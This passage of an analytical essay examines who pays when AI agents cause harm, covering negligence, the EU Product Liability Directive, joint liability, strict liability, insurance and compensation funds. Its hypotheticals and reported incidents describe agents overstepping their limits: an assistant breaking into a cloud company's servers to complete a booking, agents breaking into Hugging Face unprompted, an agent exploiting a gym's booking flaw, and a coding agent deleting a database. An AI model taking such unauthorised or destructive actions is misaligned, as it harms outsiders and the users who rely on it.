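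Liability also depends on the kind of loss. Garcia's claim concerned a death, and courts have long held manufacturers liable to strangers for physical injury. The courier lost only income. English and American courts rarely let people recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger, because one mistake can cost thousands of people money in ways that nobody can trace. The courier could sue the shop more easily, since it sent the false accusation in its own name. A claim against the model's developer would probably fail even if poor training had caused the accusation. Yet agents that do office work will mostly cause purely financial losses.

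Settlements may keep a developer's duties uncertain for years. A company has the most reason to settle the claims it is most likely to lose, and a settlement can compensate one family without establishing the law for the next. State attorneys general are better placed than families to insist on a judgment, because they can seek orders on future conduct and don't need money for a victim's care.

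## Who pays the injured person, and how is the loss then shared?

A person harmed by an agent needs compensation long before appeal courts work out what developers owe. If she has a contract with a firm in the chain, as the kettle customer does, she can sue under it. Most other people must rely on negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It is uncertain how well that law will work for agents. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that even Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

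### Proving negligence

Alice's assistant broke into cloud company Z's servers to fetch her details and exposed other people's documents. Suppose one of those people loses money to an identity thief and sues Company Y, which built the assistant. The victim must show that Y owed her a duty of care, that Y breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that a reasonable firm could have foreseen that kind of loss. If she also sues the model's developer, she must prove all four points against the developer too.

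IMDA's working group generally agreed that Y could foresee harm to outsiders if Y was careless. But Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship between the two sides, and Y had never dealt with this woman. If Y owed her a duty, it might owe one to everybody with a document online. One reply is that firms sell agents for large-scale use, and people already expect those firms to fix security flaws. Another is that a firm with control over an agent's behaviour should consider the people it may harm. These are good reasons to recognise a duty to outsiders, but a court would still have to decide how far it extends.

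She then has to show what Y should have done differently. With a conventional program, an expert can often point to the faulty line of code, but Y deliberately left the details to the assistant because that is what its customers pay for. She can always argue that Y should have specified more, but there is no accepted standard for how much is enough.

Proving the cause may be the most expensive step. The break-in resulted from the model's training, Y's instructions and safeguards, and Alice's request. The assistant might also behave differently if an expert repeated the test. Some of IMDA's members thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to find the fault in a trained model. For instance, nobody can say exactly how many examples a model needs, and it is hard to check that people labelled them all correctly. Other members replied that courts had dealt with difficult evidence before.

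Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, agrees with the second group and compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped the patient. The comparison works well for uncertainty about what would have happened with more care, but less well for access to evidence, because a patient can usually get her medical records, while a developer keeps its training data secret.

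The last step is foreseeability. A defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a case IMDA's paper cites, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an unlikely explosion, which badly burned a boy. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. Similarly, a company can foresee that its trading agent might lose people money without expecting it to steal from other people's accounts.

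The outcome therefore depends largely on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. "Financial loss" covers almost anything an office agent might do, while "loss from a computer break-in" covers much less. Y could argue that a break-in was a wildly disproportionate way to book a class, and that nobody would expect it from a personal assistant.

Some of IMDA's members replied that unpredictability is itself foreseeable, so no firm can claim to be surprised when an agent does something unexpected. That argument is too general, because it would make every conceivable harm foreseeable. The group accepted that foreseeability would remain a problem unless somebody defined the type of harm.

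The reply is much stronger for kinds of harm that agents have already caused. IMDA published its paper in May 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed them to target it. Y could answer that this happened during a hacking test, but the Australian agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system had been given an ordinary errand. After these incidents, a firm that sells an agent capable of exploiting security flaws can hardly call a break-in unforeseeable.

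### The EU's rules on defective products

For some kinds of harm, an injured person in the EU does not have to prove carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

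Suppose an agent that runs the heating in a care home turns it off on a freezing night, and several residents end up in hospital. The model misread a temperature sensor, and the software firm that built the agent had not included a fixed minimum temperature. The night staff ignored an alarm.

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, add that it makes no difference whether the software runs on the customer's own computer or in the cloud. The software firm is therefore a manufacturer, and Article 8 makes it liable for the whole agent, including any defective component it built in.

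The maker of a defective component is liable too. The directive does not mention language models, but they seem to fit its definition of a component, which includes intangible items integrated into a product. If the developer is outside the EU, the residents can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

A volunteer who maintains a free program for a hundred software firms is exempt from liability, but a firm that builds the program into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

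The care home is not normally liable under the directive, because Article 8 covers those who make, import or supply products, not those who use them. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. Otherwise, national law determines what the care home owes for ignoring the alarm.

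A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but it can make a manufacturer pay for the harm a missing update causes. If the software firm supplied the update and the care home never installed it, the firm has a good defence.

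The rules on evidence address the problem that would probably defeat the identity theft victim. Under Article 9, once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Article 10 then lets the court presume a defect in several situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
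- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect is likely.

Under the recitals, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The defendant can still rebut any of these presumptions. The second presumption will be less useful for a while because the EU has postponed most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

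Article 15 also prevents contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so the twelve-month caps common in sellers' terms would not affect the residents. Listing every conceivable danger doesn't protect the manufacturer either, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The model developer's best defence may be Article 11's rule that a component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The developer could argue that every model sometimes misreads a sensor, so the missing minimum temperature was the real defect. That argument would often be fair for rare errors, but it would be much weaker if the developer knew that its model misread this kind of sensor and told nobody.

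EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, noted on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. One private party normally cannot sue another under a directive until national law implements it, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules for now.

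### Most of the harm that office agents do falls outside the directive

Only individuals can claim, and Article 6 allows claims only for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The recitals rule out claims based only on financial loss, privacy infringements or discrimination.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
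|---|---|
| A heating agent injures care home residents | Yes |
| An assistant destroys someone's only copies of family photographs | Yes |
| A refund agent wrongly refuses a customer's money | No, because she has only lost money |
| A false complaint costs a courier his work | No, because he has only lost income |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No, because companies cannot claim and the data was for work |
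| A hiring agent unfairly rejects an applicant | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| An assistant exposes private documents | No, because data protection law deals with leaks |

The boundary can produce odd results. If the false accusation made the courier clinically depressed, he might be able to claim for the illness and any income he lost because of it. Another courier who lost just as much work but stayed healthy would have no claim.

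One reason for these limits is that companies can insure themselves and bargain over who bears a loss, but the courier never had a chance to bargain. The directive leaves other claims under national law intact, though he could still face the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial losses.

A second EU law, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have made some of these claims easier to prove. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, courts would have presumed a causal link in certain claims about AI unless the defendant rebutted it, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. As a result, the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, claims based on fault generally depend on each country's own law.

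### When one of the firms can't pay

Suppose the residents' losses come to €900,000. A court finds the model developer 50% responsible, the software firm 30% and the care home 20%, but the software firm is insolvent and has no insurance.

If each party is liable only for its own share, the developer pays €450,000 and the care home €180,000. The residents receive €630,000 and never recover the other €270,000.

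Under joint and several liability, the residents can demand the full €900,000 from either solvent party. Article 12 of the directive applies this rule when several firms are liable under the directive, while national law decides whether a careless deployer is jointly liable with them. Whoever pays the residents can then seek contributions from the others.

But somebody still has to bear the software firm's €270,000, and the directive leaves it to national law to decide who. If the missing share stays with whoever paid first, the result depends on whom the residents chose to sue. If the developer pays the whole sum, it can recover €180,000 from the care home and bears the remaining €720,000. If the care home pays the whole sum, it can recover €450,000 from the developer and bears the remaining €450,000, although it was only 20% responsible.

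The alternative is to divide the missing share between the remaining parties in proportion to their responsibility. The developer and the care home were responsible in the ratio 50 to 20, so the developer bears five-sevenths of the total loss and the care home two-sevenths.

| Rule | Residents receive | Developer bears | Care home bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | €630,000 | €450,000 | €180,000 |
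| Joint liability, developer pays first and bears the gap | €900,000 | €720,000 | €180,000 |
| Joint liability, care home pays first and bears the gap | €900,000 | €450,000 | €450,000 |
| Joint liability, gap divided in proportion | €900,000 | about €642,900 | about €257,100 |

The last rule is the fairest, because it compensates the residents in full and gives the same result no matter whom they sue. The developer can object that it pays about 71% of the loss when it was only 50% responsible. But if it didn't, the residents would bear part of a loss they did nothing to cause. The developer and the care home also chose to do business with the software firm, and either could have insisted that the firm carry insurance.

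The directive makes one exception to help small software makers. A manufacturer that uses a small firm's software as a component can agree by contract not to recover compensation from that firm. The injured person can still sue the small firm, so the agreement only affects how the two businesses share the loss.

### Strict liability or fault?

The Product Liability Directive imposes a form of strict liability, so a manufacturer can be liable however careful it was. The victim still has to show a defect, though, and some people want liability to be stricter.

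Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would extend the American rules for exceptionally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, to advanced AI. Under these rules, those who engage in such activities pay for the harm even if they took every precaution. Porcaro argues that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

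IMDA's group discussed a similar English rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. Some members found the escaping water a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were reluctant to call agents dangerous. Both views have merit because agents differ so much. An agent that can break into computers resembles the reservoir much more than one that can only draft refund letters does.

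Some politicians support the idea. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new AI liability law. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act is mainly about preventing harm and gives victims no general right to compensation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

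Members of IMDA's group noted that under strict liability, the injured person does not have to argue over whether the training, the design or the deployment was at fault, and the firms are left to settle that among themselves. Strict liability could also encourage firms to build better safeguards and to sell agents for narrower purposes.

There is also an economic argument, which Shavell made in his 1980 article. Under negligence law, a firm that takes reasonable care does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may run a risky activity too often. Suppose a firm earns €30 from each task its agent does, and each task causes outsiders €40 of harm on average even after all reasonable precautions. A careful firm would continue under negligence law, but strict liability would give it a reason to stop or find a safer method.

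This argument assumes that the firm's earnings reflect all the benefit. If each task also brings other people €25 of benefit that the firm can't charge for, the total benefit is €55, and strict liability would stop a service worth having. Herbosch calls this benefit externalisation and considers it, along with complexity and opacity, one of the few ways AI differs from ordinary products.

Critics in IMDA's group worried most about open-ended liability. Unlike a reservoir's flood, which can reach only the land around it, an agent's mistake can spread in ways nobody can predict, and firms might stay out of some markets rather than accept unlimited risk. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that strict liability may not work and could curtail open-source AI. Strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' markets,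 because a developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to do the work itself, where it has more control.

Strict liability gives firms a reason to invest in testing, which weakens another objection, that it treats firms that test the same as those that don't. Both have to pay for the harm they cause, but a firm whose testing reduces its accidents from twenty a year to two also pays less. The concern about users is more serious, because people who never bear a loss have less reason to limit what their agents can do. This justifies letting a court reduce the compensation of careless users, as Article 13 of the directive allows, but not refusing compensation to the people whose documents the assistant exposed, since they had no control over it.

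Herbosch would keep and refine existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence. One proposal is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a seller is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, while someone who alleges a bad design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The proposal would help victims of badly trained models, but courts would still have to decide how much data is adequate, a question some of IMDA's members thought nobody could answer. Herbosch writes about AI that performs specific tasks, so the argument may apply less well to general-purpose agents, whose possible harms are harder to list.

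IMDA's group considered several compromises. The law could restrict strict liability to high-risk uses or to products for consumers, or it could keep the fault requirement but make the firms prove they were not at fault. It could also limit liability according to how many steps separate the loss from the agent. In Alice's case, Z's repair costs might be one step away and the identity thefts two. Such a limit would make a firm's risk easier to estimate, but it would leave out some of the people who most need help.

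### When everyone took care

A negligence claim fails if every party took reasonable care. Suppose Y and the developer tested the assistant thoroughly and followed the best practice available, but the assistant still found a new way into Z's servers, and 300 people lost €3,000 each, €900,000 in total.

One answer is to let the victims bear the loss. It costs nothing to administer, and people already bear many losses that are nobody's fault. But these victims gained nothing from the assistant, while Alice, Y and the developer all did.

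Even under the Product Liability Directive, the victim sometimes bears the loss from an undiscoverable defect. Article 11 excuses a manufacturer if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, although Article 18 lets countries remove this defence in some circumstances. But the recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Article 11 and the recitals are consistent if courts treat the agent's known unpredictability as the defect, since a manufacturer could easily discover that. If courts instead ask whether the manufacturer could have discovered this particular way into Z's servers, the defence will succeed more often.

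A second answer is a law that names one party to pay first and lets it recover from the others later. The victims then don't have to wait for the firms to settle their dispute. IMDA's group suggested choosing that party by its ability to pay or its closeness to the harm, but expected the choice to be difficult. Y is a reasonable candidate because its name is on the assistant, but it may be a small firm. The developer probably has more money, but the victims may not know which model the assistant uses.

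The usual way of dividing the loss, by fault, also fails because nobody was at fault. The firms could instead divide it in proportion to what each earned from the product. If each subscriber pays €20 a month, of which Y keeps €12 and the developer gets €8, Y would bear €540,000 and the developer €360,000. This does not reward either firm for being safer, but that matters less for harm that neither could reasonably have prevented.

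A third answer is to cap liability. With a cap of €500,000, each of the three hundred victims would receive about €1,667 of the €3,000 they lost. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, and it might persuade legislators to extend strict liability to purely financial losses. In the EU, a cap could apply only to losses outside the Product Liability Directive, which bars caps on liability for the harms it covers.

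Insurance could pay the victims and spread the cost over everyone who uses such agents. Suppose a million people use the assistant, and each year one in 100,000 of their assistants breaks into someone's computers and causes €900,000 of harm. That makes ten break-ins and €9 million of harm a year, or €9 per user before the insurer's costs. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the cost would be €90 per user. Insurers have little experience for judging which rate is right, so they may charge too much or refuse cover.

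The risks are also connected. Insurers usually rely on accidents happening independently, but a million assistants may run on the same model. If one bad update causes 500 break-ins in a week, the loss is €450 million, or fifty years of premiums at €9 per user a year. Insurers would therefore want a limit on what they pay. IMDA's group left insurance for later study.

A compensation fund could pay above that limit, or when no firm is liable or the liable firm is insolvent. Article 8 of the directive allows EU countries to use or create such schemes for victims of defective products, preferably without public money. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau has long compensated people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers, using money from motor insurers. A similar fund for agents could help the courier if he cannot find out whose agent accused him, provided it covered lost income.

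If every firm paid the same fee into the fund, careful firms would subsidise careless ones. The fund could charge higher fees to firms whose agents have caused more harm and to firms that keep no records of what their agents do. If an investigation later shows that one of the firms was careless, the fund should also be able to reclaim its payments from that firm.
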